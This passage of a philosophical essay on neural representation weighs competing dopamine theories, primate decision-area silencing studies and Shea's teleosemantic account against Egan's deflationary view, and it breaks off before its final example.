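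These results are strong evidence against the standard version of the error account. But the account assigns values to situations, so its predictions depend on how the animal divides its experience into situations. Jeong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every way of dividing it. For example, they found that when the sugar stopped coming, mice stopped licking at the tone well before their dopamine response to it disappeared. A defender of the account could say that the mice learned they were in a new situation without sugar, while the tone kept its old value. The defender would then have to explain why dopamine followed the old value and licking didn't. If the account can explain any result by redescribing the animal's situation, then explaining this result gives it little support.

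### Replies and new experiments

The most direct reply came from an experiment by Qian and colleagues, which *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* discusses. Animals first learn that a cue leads to reward, and then begin to get extra rewards at other times, which weakens their response to the cue. A different cue announces the extra rewards in some cases but not in others. On the error account, unannounced rewards should weaken the response more, because they raise the value of waiting and so the original cue marks less of an improvement. On the retrospective account, the announcement should make no difference, because the original cue fails to precede the extra rewards in either case. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened the response more.

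*Memory erasure* responds that the animals may treat the two cues as alike. If so, every announced reward still follows a cue of the familiar kind, which helps preserve the original association. This explanation is reasonable, but it gives the retrospective account some of the flexibility that makes the error account hard to test. The explanation would be more convincing if the protection shrank as the two cues became less similar.

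Defenders of the error account have also questioned what licking reveals. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* found that when extra rewards weaken the link between cue and reward, licking tracks the dopamine response more closely than the cue's value. If that is right, researchers can't infer an animal's expectations directly from its licking, which some of the eleven tests do. But the finding doesn't explain why dopamine outlasted licking when the sugar stopped.

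*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn from each pairing of cue and reward in proportion to the time between rewards, rather than by a fixed amount as is usually assumed. So six pairings spread over an hour would teach a mouse about as much as sixty in the same hour. The retrospective account explains this, whereas standard temporal-difference models predict that sixty pairings would teach far more. However, the finding bears more on how fast animals learn than on what dopamine represents, because a temporal-difference model could accommodate it by letting the learning rate α grow with the time between rewards and leaving the error unchanged. The standard theory gives no reason for α to behave this way, though.

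*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* found that the time between trials also affects the slow rise in dopamine that sometimes occurs as a reward approaches. An error account could fit this if animals discounted later rewards less when trials came close together, but it is unclear why they would. The paper accepts that other theories could be made to fit, but argues that the retrospective account explains the result more simply.

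Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, measured rapid changes in dopamine inside healthy people's noses while the participants learned about drinks or money. The dopamine peaks moved from the rewards to the cues that predicted them, and in the money task they adjusted quickly when the size or timing of the reward changed. The error account predicts this pattern, and the results extend the classic finding to people and to a different kind of reward. But both accounts predict stronger responses to cues as learning goes on, so these results distinguish between them much less than the experiments in mice do.

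By late 2026, the evidence strongly supported the claim, shared by both accounts, that dopamine release in the ventral striatum affects what an animal learns and reflects a comparison between what has just happened and a baseline the animal has built up from experience. Shea's claim that the signal represents the content of another representation depends on that baseline being an expectation of reward, for which the evidence was weaker.

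### One error or many

A different line of research keeps the idea of an error but challenges the idea that all dopamine neurons signal the same one. Suppose that a cue leads to either 0 or 10 units of juice, with equal probability. A learner that corrects its expectation equally in both directions will end up expecting about 5. Now let the learning rate be α⁺ when the error is positive and α⁻ when it is negative. The expectation settles where the two corrections balance:

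α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻).

The expectation settles at 7.5 if α⁺ is three times α⁻, and at 2.5 if α⁻ is three times α⁺. A brain with both kinds of learner would therefore hold a range of expectations for the same cue. If the juice were always 5 units, the expectations would all settle at 5, so their spread carries information about the spread of rewards that an average leaves out.

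Dabney and colleagues reported evidence for such a system in 2020, from recordings of dopamine neurons in mice. The neurons switched from dips in firing to bursts at different sizes of reward, whereas they should all have switched at the same size if they shared one expectation. Those that switched at larger rewards also tended to respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, as the theory predicts. From the neurons' responses, the researchers could partly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received.

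Shea took the signal to be about an expectation of average reward. On the newer account, each neuron's signal is about that neuron's own expectation, which may be higher or lower than the average, so the content he assigned would have to change. The signals would still represent the contents of other representations, so his more general claim would hold.

Groups of dopamine neurons may also carry information that no single neuron does. According to *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, the pattern of firing across a small group of these neurons in rats indicates which sensory event the animal mispredicted, which isn't apparent from individual neurons or their average activity. If other brain areas use this pattern, the same neurons could represent the size of an error through their average firing and what the error was about through the pattern.

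The signal may also differ between the areas that receive it. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* reports that in monkeys, dopamine release varied with the size of the expected reward at only 17 of 37 sites in the striatum. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) measured release in several brain areas at once in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*. Release in the striatum mostly followed reward prediction error, while release in the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala depended more on stimulus intensity. So even if the prediction-error account is right about the striatum, it would be a mistake to assign the same content to dopamine release everywhere in the brain.

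## From information carried to one specific content

Most of the correlations between an animal's internal states and the world play no part in what the animal does. To find out what a state represents, a researcher can first check that the animal uses it, then work out which steps it contributes to. Several conditions that occur together in the animal's life usually remain as candidates for what the state represents, and Shea offers a way to choose among them.

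### Signals that predict a decision

The silencing experiment on the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), mentioned earlier, shows why skipping the first check is risky. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) had two monkeys watch a patch of motion for about a second, judge its overall direction and report it by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from LIP and from the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual system that responds to motion. While the monkeys watched, firing in LIP climbed or fell steadily, and it changed faster when the motion was stronger, as one would expect of neurons that add up evidence until the monkey decides.

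LIP activity also predicted the monkeys' choices better than MT activity did. Suppose a monkey sees the same motion twice and makes a different choice each time. A neuron's choice probability is the chance of correctly matching each choice to its occasion from that neuron's firing alone. It is 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to the choice and 1 for a perfect predictor. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

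The team then silenced each area in turn with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. Silencing MT cut the monkeys' sensitivity to direction by 68.5%. Silencing LIP cut it by 3.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and did not push the monkeys towards either target. So although LIP better predicted the decisions, the monkeys did not seem to need it to make them.

Electrodes a millimetre from the injection site confirmed that the drug had silenced neurons in LIP. In another task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered locations, they chose locations on the affected side less often and aimed at them less accurately. LIP therefore contributed to some of their behaviour, though apparently not to their judgements of motion.

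Another part of the brain might have taken over those judgements. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this, both within and across sessions, and found none. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side that the silenced hemisphere processes, so that the other hemisphere would be less able to compensate. The monkeys still judged the motion about as well as before. The researchers still accepted that LIP might normally work alongside other areas that do the same job.

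Six years later, a larger intervention produced the effect that the earlier study had not found. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) mapped the relevant part of LIP in four monkeys, silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as the earlier team had, and tracked the monkeys' choices trial by trial. Two monkeys judged motion, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first hundred trials, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias, they were initially right about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80% to 100% when the other one was.

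The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and was almost gone after 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Other neurons had evidently come to compensate for the silenced ones.

Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier study silenced only some of the relevant neurons, so the rest could make up for the loss sooner. They also suggest that the movements in its display were so conspicuous that the monkeys had little need to add up evidence over time. This second explanation is less convincing, because Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with the moving dots used in earlier experiments.

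If other neurons can take over within minutes, finding no effect is weak evidence that an animal wasn't using a state, but an effect that appears at once and then fades is good evidence that it was. Silencing LIP shifted choices away from one side without consistently making the monkeys worse at telling the alternatives apart. This fading bias doesn't settle what LIP represents, because it could occur if the neurons represented either the evidence for a target on that side or how worthwhile it was to look there.

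A single correlation with choice may also combine signals that affect the decision with signals that only reflect it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* aims to separate the two by comparing choice probability before and after silencing neurons in MT or V4, another visual area.

### Decodable and used

Researchers disagree about whether a signal that an animal doesn't use should count as a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to three ways of using the word. In the loosest sense, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. In a stricter sense, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format that some later stage could read. In the strictest sense, the state must affect what the system does.

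Information can be present in a format that is hard to use. Suppose that two neurons are each either silent (0) or active (1), and that a face is in view whenever exactly one of them is active. Together they carry complete information about whether there is a face. Researchers often look for such information with a linear decoder, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and answers "face" if the total exceeds a threshold:

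w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ.

The decoder needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ to be right when only one neuron is active, and θ ≥ 0 to be right when both are silent. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the decoder wrongly outputs "face" when both neurons are active. A third neuron that fired only when exactly one of the other two did would add no information about faces, but a linear decoder could read the answer from it.

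The signals leaving the eye contain information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder can't extract it until later stages of the visual system have reorganised it. This is why many neuroscientists treat a linear decoder's success as a sign that the next stage of the brain could read the information too.

Researchers build the decoder, though, and the brain may contain nothing like it. A single LIP neuron predicts a monkey's choice better than a single MT neuron does, yet silencing MT impaired the monkey's judgement far more. A decoder can also fail when the information is present, because the information may be in a format the decoder can't read or the recording may be too coarse to pick it up. Similarly, a probe trained on an artificial neural network may extract information that the network doesn't use.

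Baker and colleagues do not rank the three senses, because each suits a different project. An engineer who wants to help a paralysed person move a robotic arm needs brain activity from which a computer can decode the intended movement, whether or not the brain uses that activity. Shea needs the strictest sense, because his argument concerns states that help explain behaviour.

Even evidence that the brain uses a state often does little to narrow down the state's content, as with the mice's place cells. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to the area impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. So the brain uses the area's activity to recognise faces, but we would expect much the same results if the activity represented face-like shapes rather than faces.

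### Finding the algorithm

The next question is which series of steps the state belongs to. Shea's device for cutting and joining shapes shows how much this matters. The table uses the earlier example, in which the first group has three shapes with a total area of 12 square centimetres and the second has two with a total area of 8.

| Stage | Shapes | Total area | Content if the device multiplies | Content if the device adds |
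|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 3 | 12 | the number 3 | an area of 12 |
| Second group | 2 | 8 | the number 2 | an area of 8 |
| First group after cutting | 6 | 12 | the product, 6 | an area of 12 |
| Second group after cutting | 6 | 8 | the product, 6 | an area of 8 |
| Output | 6 | 20 | the product, 6 | the sum, 20 |

The two calculations happen at different steps. If the device multiplies, it has the answer as soon as it has cut up the shapes, and joining the pieces doesn't change the answer. If it adds, cutting the shapes doesn't change the areas, and the whole calculation happens when the pieces join.

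What counts as a mistake also differs. Suppose a fault makes two of the output shapes merge, leaving five shapes with a total area of 20. A teacher using the device to multiply would get the wrong answer, but a printer using it to add up ink would get the right one. If the six output shapes instead shrank to a total area of 18, the teacher's answer would be right and the printer's wrong.

For the same reason, Shea counts a shape of 4 square centimetres and a shape of 5 square centimetres as different vehicles when the device adds, but as the same vehicle when it multiplies.

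However, the setting can't make the device into whatever its user wants. A teacher couldn't use it to demonstrate subtraction, because neither the number nor the area of the output shapes gives the difference between the inputs. A content is a serious candidate only if the system's steps make sense given that content and help the system do what it is for.

In brains, evidence about the steps often shows that different states do different jobs. People can judge whether they heard more tones than they saw dots, and there is evidence that one region of the parietal cortex keeps track of number in both cases. Some other state must record whether the items were tones or dots, since people respond to the two differently. Shea thinks the parietal activity represents number in both cases, rather than number of tones in one and number of dots in the other, because this explains how people can compare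 the two so easily. He applies similar reasoning to a study of prefrontal cortex in monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of the same set of dots.

### What a system is for

Candidates that fit the algorithm may still go together in the system's environment, as being a fly and being food do for the frog. To choose among them, Shea looks at what the system achieves. He calls an outcome a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and under a range of external conditions, and if at least one of the following is also true:

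- Producing the outcome contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems of that kind.
- The system learned to produce it through feedback.
- The system is an organism, and producing the outcome has contributed directly to its survival.
- Someone designed the system to produce it.

Moving the arm and getting the grape both help explain why macaques reach for grapes. But moving the arm helps only because it gets the grape, so getting the grape is the task function. An outcome can meet one condition for being a task function without meeting the others. For example, a rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Learning makes this a task function, even though it does nothing for the rat's survival. Unlike the other conditions, design depends on the designer's thoughts, which already have content, so it can't explain where content comes from in the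 first place.

Shea's simplest illustration is a small vehicle that moves back and forth along a line. An internal state r goes up with the vehicle's distance from the start of the line, and another state, t, holds a target value. The vehicle computes

δ = t − r

and sets its velocity according to δ. If t is 10 and the vehicle is 4 units along the line, δ is 6 and the vehicle moves forward. At 10, δ is 0 and the vehicle stops. If someone then pushes it on to 12, δ becomes −2 and it comes back.

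At first, t changes at random from time to time, so the vehicle keeps heading for new places. Eventually it happens to stop at a power source and recharges, which fixes t at its current value. From then on, the vehicle returns to the power source from anywhere on the line. Reaching the power source is now one of the vehicle's task functions, because the vehicle does so robustly and learned to through feedback.

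Robustness would not be enough without such a history. Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together a vehicle that always heads for one spot. If a random event then makes it head for a different spot, we have no reason to call this a malfunction rather than just a change. Shea thinks we would have a reason once the vehicle had recharged at the first spot a few times, because recharging there would help explain why it was still running. But his definition counts survival only in organisms, so strictly speaking the vehicle would have to learn from recharging.

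On this view, Swampman's states would have no content when he appeared, but would begin to acquire it as he learned things and kept himself alive. This is easier to accept than the view that he could never represent anything because he has no ancestors, but it won't satisfy people who think he would see the swamp around him from the first moment.

### The correlation-strength test

Each state of the vehicle correlates with several things. For instance, r correlates with the vehicle's position, with activity in its sensors and, if there is a lamp at one end of the line, with the brightness of the light. An explanation of how the vehicle reaches the power source could use any of these correlations. But brightness and sensor activity are relevant only because they correlate with position. An explanation that uses position directly doesn't need this extra link.

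Shea calls the more direct kind of information "unmediated explanatory information", or UE information. We can call it "explanatory information" for short. A state R carries explanatory information about a condition C if R's correlation with C directly explains how the system achieves its task functions by following its algorithm. On Shea's theory, R then represents C.

The correlation must also hold for the same reason in all the conditions where the system relies on it. Suppose a certain shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria in meat and, by coincidence, of poison in leaves. Someone who learned to avoid meat of that colour and then avoided the leaves too would avoid the poison only by luck.

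On Shea's theory, the firing of the frog's neurons represents something like a nutritious flying object. The correlation between the firing and such objects directly explains how the frog gets fed, while the correlation with small dark things explains it only if we add that small dark things are usually food.

It isn't always obvious which explanation is more direct, so Shea adds a practical check, the correlation-strength test, which he calls the "evidential test". One starts with a provisional content for each of the system's states, then imagines one state's correlation with some condition in the environment becoming stronger or weaker. The best candidate for that state's content is the condition for which strengthening the correlation most increases the system's chance of achieving its task functions, and weakening it most reduces that chance.

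Suppose that r matches the vehicle's true position on 80% of occasions, and that the vehicle reaches the power source on exactly those occasions. Suppose also that brightness indicates position correctly only 90% of the time, because shadows sometimes fall across the line. The vehicle would always reach the power source if r always matched position, but only 90% of the time if r always matched brightness. Both changes would help, but matching position would help more, so r probably represents position.

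The result would be the same if r currently matched brightness more closely than position. The test therefore avoids the mistake of assigning a state whatever content it correlates with most strongly. It also works for states that control movement. If the wheels sometimes slip, a closer match between the state that drives them and the vehicle's actual velocity would help most, so that state probably represents velocity.

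The test must be limited to natural properties, because otherwise an artificial condition could do better than any sensible one. If r were a perfect sign that the vehicle was at a certain position and that everything in it was working properly, the vehicle would succeed even more reliably. Shea rules out such conditions because they make poor causal explanations. That seems right, but the test then relies on a prior judgement about which properties can explain things.

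Even with the restriction, the test can give the wrong answer. If a system has a backup, weakening an important correlation may do little harm. If a system compares two noisy quantities and picks the larger, making one less noisy can lead to more wrong choices. It can also be unclear what it means to change one correlation without changing the others, since anything that made r track brightness better would usually make it track position better too.

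The test also can't distinguish between contents that have always been true together in the system's history. The state t correlates equally well with the location of a power source and the location of something worth reaching, and the vehicle has never come across one without the other. Shea accepts that there is no fact about which of these t represents. This is plausible for such a simple vehicle, because nothing it does depends on the difference.

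### Individual or category

The test also fails to settle one of Shea's main examples, a neural network called ALCOVE that the psychologist John Kruschke described in 1992. Its input nodes respond to features of an object, such as brightness and size. They feed a hidden layer of "exemplar nodes", each responding to one particular object. These in turn feed output nodes for two categories, A and B. Shea imagines that the network has learned to put each object into the correct one of two boxes, so its task function is to sort objects correctly.

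Suppose that object 1 belongs in category A. When the exemplar node for object 1 is active, each of the following becomes more likely:

1. The input nodes are active in a certain pattern.
2. The object has the visual features characteristic of object 1.
3. The object is object 1.
4. The object has the visual features characteristic of category A.
5. The object belongs to category A.
6. The network will put the object in box A.

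The correlations are listed from strongest to weakest, with the last two equally strong. Shea concludes that the node represents object 1, even though its correlation with object 1 is neither the strongest nor the one most closely tied to the final result.

The test gives clear results for the other two layers. A closer correlation with category would improve the sorting most at the output layer, and a closer correlation with visual features would improve it most at the input layer. Several objects from both categories can activate the same input node, so making that node track a single object or category would help the network sort some objects but make it worse at sorting others.

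Strengthening the exemplar node's correlation with object 1 would improve the network's sorting as much as strengthening its correlation with category A. Suppose that category A contains objects 1 and 2, and category B contains objects 3 and 4. When the node for object 1 is active, the object is object 1 on 80% of occasions, object 2 on 10% and object 3 on 10%. The network puts the object in box A each time, so it is right on 90% of occasions. If the node responded only to object 1, or only to members of category A, the network would be right every time the node was active. When the node responds to object 2, the network still sorts correctly, because objects 1 and 2 both belong in box A.

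The test even seems to favour the category when the correlations get weaker. If the node responded to object 2 on 20% of occasions and to object 1 on only 70%, its correlation with object 1 would be weaker, but the sorting would be no worse. If its correlation with category A weakened at all, the sorting would be worse.

For Shea, the algorithm determines what the exemplar nodes represent. If they represent individual objects, the network goes from features to an object and from the object to its category. If they represent categories, the network computes the category in the hidden layer and again at the output. The nodes for objects 1 and 2 would then have the same content, and the explanation would leave out the fact that the network keeps them separate.

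This is a good reason, because the separation could affect what the network does. Suppose the trainer moved object 2 to category B. The network could learn this by changing only the connections from the node for object 2. If the hidden layer registered only the category, the network would first have to learn to tell the two objects apart.

Shea's preference for "object 1" over "an object with the visual features characteristic of object 1" is less well supported. A network that combined single features and then assigned the combination to a category would also use each layer for something different. If two objects looked the same but belonged in different boxes, tracking the individual object would improve the sorting more than tracking its appearance, and the test would support Shea. But if every object in training looked different, it is hard to see why one content would explain the network's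 success better than the other.

### When a match between structures matters

The correlations of individual vehicles are not always enough to explain success. A place cell's correlation with a location can help a rat register where it is, but planning a route requires information about how locations relate to one another. According to Shea, the rat gets this information from a structural correspondence between its place cells and the places around it.

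Suppose that a mapping f pairs each vehicle v with something in the world. A relation V between vehicles corresponds to a relation H between things in the world if, for every pair of vehicles,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On a map, V might be "less than 5 centimetres apart" and H "less than 5 kilometres apart". In the rat, V is the tendency of one place cell to activate another, and H is the nearness of the places the two cells correspond to. These links between cells probably form as the rat explores and the cells fire one after another.

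The alarm calls of vervet monkeys show that such a correspondence can easily exist without determining any content. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually found higher up than leopards, and leopards higher up than snakes. We can therefore define a relation that orders the calls from eagle to leopard to snake, and it corresponds exactly to the relation of being higher up. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and are not sensitive to the relation between the calls, so that relation represents nothing about height.

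Shea calls a correspondence exploitable only if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and the relation in the world matters to the system's task functions. A rat's place cells can form a map even though cells for neighbouring locations don't lie side by side in the hippocampus, because the relevant relation is which cells activate which. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring neurons do respond to neighbouring parts of the retina, but neuroscientists debate whether later processing depends on this arrangement. If it doesn't, the arrangement is not exploitable, however closely it matches the retina.

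A correspondence is exploited if it directly explains how the system achieves its task functions. When a rat is resting, its place cells sometimes fire in sequences that match routes it has taken before. Before it sets off, they can also fire in sequences that match the route it is about to take, and these routes lead to places where it has found food or can see some. For simplicity, Shea supposes that the rat runs through several such sequences and takes the route whose sequence finishes soonest.

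Suppose a rat at A can reach food at D through B, or through C and then E, and all neighbouring places are the same distance apart. The sequence of cells for A, B and D has two steps, while the one for A, C, E and D has three. Choosing the sequence with fewer steps gives the rat the shorter route only because the links between the cells match the distances between the places. If someone artificially linked the cells for two places on opposite sides of a wall, the rat should plan a route through the wall.

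Place cells' correlations with locations determine which location each cell represents, and a link between two cells represents that their locations are close. Shea argues that the links could sometimes also determine which location a cell represents. If a new cell joined the network without ever responding to the rat's surroundings, its links to other cells could still make it represent a particular place, much as an unlabelled dot on a paper map represents a particular spot because of its position relative to the towns.

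How well the rat's map supports Shea's account depends on whether rats plan in this way. The sequences match the route a rat is about to take, but this is a correlation with choice, like the firing in LIP, and the rat could have chosen the route by some other means. The experiment that used light to activate place cells in mice showed that the cells affect behaviour, but not that the links between them do. A better test would be to alter the links or interrupt particular sequences, and check whether the animal changes its route as the altered map predicts.

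## Whether the explanation needs content at all

Shea's argument works only if the explanation relies on the contents it ascribes. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that explanations in cognitive science never do. If she is right, even a long run of successful predictions would support the rest of an explanation but not the contents it ascribes.

### Egan's argument

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, builds her case on theories that treat parts of the brain as computing mathematical functions. One example is Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching. The brain works out where the hand and the target are, each as a vector, and subtracts one from the other:

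movement needed = target position − hand position.

If the hand is at (20, 10) and the target is at (50, 30), in centimetres, subtracting the hand's position from the target's gives (30, 20). Later stages turn this into changes in joint angles. A sailor who knew the distance and bearing from the home port to both the ship and some buried treasure could find the treasure by the same subtraction. The mathematical description fits the brain and the sailor equally well because it leaves out hands and treasure.

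Egan accepts that the brain's states represent vectors, which she calls mathematical content. Her argument is about content of the kind that concerns Shea, such as the position of a hand. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Content is part of a scientific theory, as opposed to a commentary on it, only if the theory uses content to tell internal states apart and a natural relation, such as a causal or evolutionary one, determines each state's content.
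2. Computational theories tell states apart by the mathematical functions they help to compute.
3. No natural relation singles out one content for a state, so researchers choose one partly according to what they want to explain.
4. So content is part of the commentary, and the theory can explain behaviour without it.

Egan calls the commentary an "intentional gloss" and the rest the "theory proper". Her view is a milder version of the linguist Noam Chomsky's. He held that there is no meaningful question about what a frog's visual states represent.

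To support the second step, Egan imagines a visual mechanism whose states track the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate tracks shadows instead, which helps its owner see. Both mechanisms compute the same functions in the same way, but a textbook author would say that one represents edges and the other represents shadows. An author writing for both planets could say that the two mechanisms represent "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows, but readers would find the book harder to use. Egan concludes that the choice of content depends on the audience.

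The example shows that a state's content can differ while the system's internal computation stays the same. Shea accepts this, since his device for cutting and joining shapes adds in one setting and multiplies in another. He denies that this makes content a gloss, because a system's setting is as much a fact about it as its internal workings. This reply does not address the claim that researchers' interests help to determine content.

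Egan argues in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that someone studying a frog's place in its habitat will probably say that its neurons represent flies, while someone studying how its visual system works might prefer to say that they represent small dark moving things.

Egan doesn't think our interests make every ascription of content acceptable. She holds that nobody could justifiably interpret a system's states as representing share prices unless those states tracked the market. Her theory proper includes the functions, algorithms and physical structures involved, and the external conditions that a state normally correlates with. She thinks these facts are enough to explain why the frog usually gets fed and why it sometimes doesn't. The gloss helps people see how the mathematics relates to the ability they wanted to explain, and it can stand in for parts of the theory that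 haven't been worked out yet.

Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, applies the view to mental states in general, including thoughts about Paris or Napoleon. Egan writes in her *Brains Blog* precis of the book that a mental state of the same kind could have had a different content, or none. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes the position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan thinks the vehicles are real physical states that cause behaviour, so she doesn't regard representations as useful fictions.

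### The rifle and the bacterium

Shea agrees with Egan that a causal description without content is always available. It covers the outside events that affect the system, the steps inside it, and its effects on the world. For the rifle, it runs from the finger's movement, through the trigger, pin and charge, to the bullet's flight. Content adds nothing here because the finger always acts through the trigger and the pin through the charge.

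Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the surrounding magnetic field, even after they die. Living ones reach oxygen-free water by swimming along the field. Natural selection favoured this behaviour, so on some theories the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water. Shea denies that they represent anything, because the bacteria respond to only one kind of input, and a description of the magnets and the swimming already covers everything the bacteria do.

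On Shea's account, a plant that closes its flowers at night only because the temperature falls doesn't represent the evening, but one that also responds to fading light may well do so. He also accepts that a thermostat with two sensors (for sunlight and thermal expansion) and two controls (a radiator valve and an air vent) has content, but admits that this content adds little or nothing to a causal explanation of how the thermostat works. A state can therefore meet his conditions for having content even when the explanation barely needs that content, and in such cases the explanation's success is poor evidence for the content.

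Content adds more to the explanation in the monkey's case, where the fuller bucket can look many different ways and the monkey can take it with many different movements. With four views and three movements, the causal description has twelve separate chains of events, and an explanation in terms of number captures the pattern they share.

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts that the step-by-step description leaves out this pattern, but denies that we need content to state it. We can say that certain neurons become more active when there are more objects in the left bucket, and that their activity leads the monkey to take that bucket. This description covers every chain without saying that the neurons represent anything. Egan seems right. The pattern shows that the explanation needs correlations with conditions outside the animal, but her theory proper already includes those.

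Shea replies that we can't tell from correlations which outcomes count as successes. A monkey that reliably takes the fuller bucket may just as reliably rattle the objects inside it, but its training rewarded only the choice of bucket. We need the history of learning or selection behind the behaviour to explain why getting the bucket is a success and rattling the objects isn't.

Egan could add this history to her theory proper. Shea thinks that she would then be accepting his view under another name, because on his theory, having a content consists in having the right combination of correlation, algorithm and history. Egan insists that the disagreement isn't just verbal, since the combination explains success without mentioning content. But if Shea's theory is correct, her explanation would still be about content, just as an explanation of why ice floats that mentions only H₂O is still about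 water. Shea's reply requires that the combination determine what a state represents, which Egan denies.

### Whether causes settle the frog's content

Egan points out that all of the following can be true of the same neurons in a frog:

- The presence of a fly causes them to fire.
- The presence of a small dark moving thing causes them to fire.
- The presence of a nutritious flying object causes them to fire.

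Shea holds that the firing represents the nutritious object, because their correlation explains how the frog gets fed without relying on the further fact that small dark things are usually food. Egan objects that it is theorists who prefer a simpler and more transparent explanation, and that the frog exploits the other correlations just as much.

Shea answers that content depends on causes, not on how easy the explanation is to follow. Longer texts tend to be harder to explain, but a text's length depends only on its word count. In the frog's case, a fly feeds the frog because of what the fly is made of, and "on no view does an object's being black cause the frog to survive".

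This goes too far. If the fly had been pale, the frog might not have snapped at it and might have gone hungry. Shea's point holds only once the frog has snapped. From then on, the object's colour makes no difference:

P(fed | snap, food, dark) = P(fed | snap, food, pale).

Replacing the food with a pellet, by contrast, makes all the difference. This is a fact about frogs, whatever anyone wants to explain.

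But an object's darkness helps to make the neurons fire, while its food value does not. A theory could tie content to the conditions that trigger a state or to the conditions that make the resulting behaviour succeed. Shea chooses success because he thinks content's main role in cognitive science is to explain success and failure. That is a good reason, but what triggers the neurons is a legitimate question too. Egan notes that Neander used the neuroscience of toads to argue that the cells behind their snapping represent a moving worm-like stimulus, a description that fits what triggers the cells better than *toad food* does.

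Researchers' interests therefore seem to partly determine which kind of causal relation matters. Once that is settled, those interests have much less influence over which content to assign. If the question is why the frog gets fed, the causal facts support food rather than dark things as the content, although Shea accepts that they may not settle whether it is *fly* or *flying nutritious object*.

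### Neurons for shape and appearance

Heemskerk accepts both of Egan's conditions for content to be part of a theory. He argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets them.

Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on images of 200 faces and found the 25 combinations of landmark positions that accounted for most of the variation in shape. One of these dimensions combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 dimensions described appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. Software generated new faces by choosing a random value for each of the 50 dimensions, and the researchers recorded how individual neurons responded. On average, a neuron was sensitive to about six of the 50 dimensions.

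Its response depended on a dot product,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀,

where the x's describe the face and the w's are the neuron's weights. Neurons in the middle face areas of the temporal lobe mostly gave weight to shape, while those in an area further forward mostly gave weight to appearance. Using the activity of about 200 neurons, the researchers could reconstruct the faces the monkeys saw with high accuracy.

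Suppose for simplicity that one number describes a face's shape and another its appearance. A shape neuron with weights (2, 0) would respond to the face (3, 1) with 6, and an appearance neuron with weights (0, 2) would respond with 2. If the appearance changed from 1 to 4, only the appearance neuron's response would change, from 2 to 8. Heemskerk argues that both neurons compute the same function, a dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be telling them apart by their content. They can't be using location, because each area contains some neurons of both kinds.

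However, the two neurons compute different functions, since one doubles the number for shape and the other doubles the number for appearance. Heemskerk responds that no mathematical principle explains why the neurons have these weights, which make sense only as a description of what each neuron responds to. That is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about what neurons respond to, so she can distinguish the two kinds of neuron without saying that either represents anything.

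Egan also requires that changing a state's content would change the system. Heemskerk takes this to mean a change in either what the system can do or how it does it. He imagines that all faces become flat, each face gives off its own sound, and the shape neurons come to carry information about the sounds. Either the monkey could no longer recognise faces, or it would recognise them in a new way and the neurons' mathematical function would have to change. But this undermines his main example, because if applying a neuron's weights to sound instead of shape changes the function, then shape neurons and appearance neurons already compute different functions.

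Heemskerk's account better meets the requirement that a natural relation determine content. On his account, a state can represent only what earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode, and this limit doesn't depend on what researchers find interesting. Suppose that a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it feeds respond to any higher rate as they do to 50. A researcher with an electrode could tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain could not, so the neuron's content can't depend on the difference.

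Chang and Tsao did the decoding themselves, though, and Heemskerk acknowledges that decoding by the monkey's own brain is still a hypothesis. Even if further work confirms it, the neural activity might represent any of several things. A certain arrangement of eyes and hairline could produce the same activity whether the monkey sees it on a real face or in a picture. When the monkey sees the picture, the activity would be in error if it represented a real face, but not if it represented an arrangement in an image.

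Heemskerk's defence is also limited in scope. He thinks the study supports contents about shape only in Chang and Tsao's technical sense, and that calling these neurons representations of *faces* is just a gloss. On his view, then, many of the contents that neuroscientists casually ascribe are glosses, as Egan says.

### Several contents in one population

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that researchers' interests help to determine content even when the causal facts are clear. They use an example with two neurons, whose firing depends on two features of the world, X and Y:

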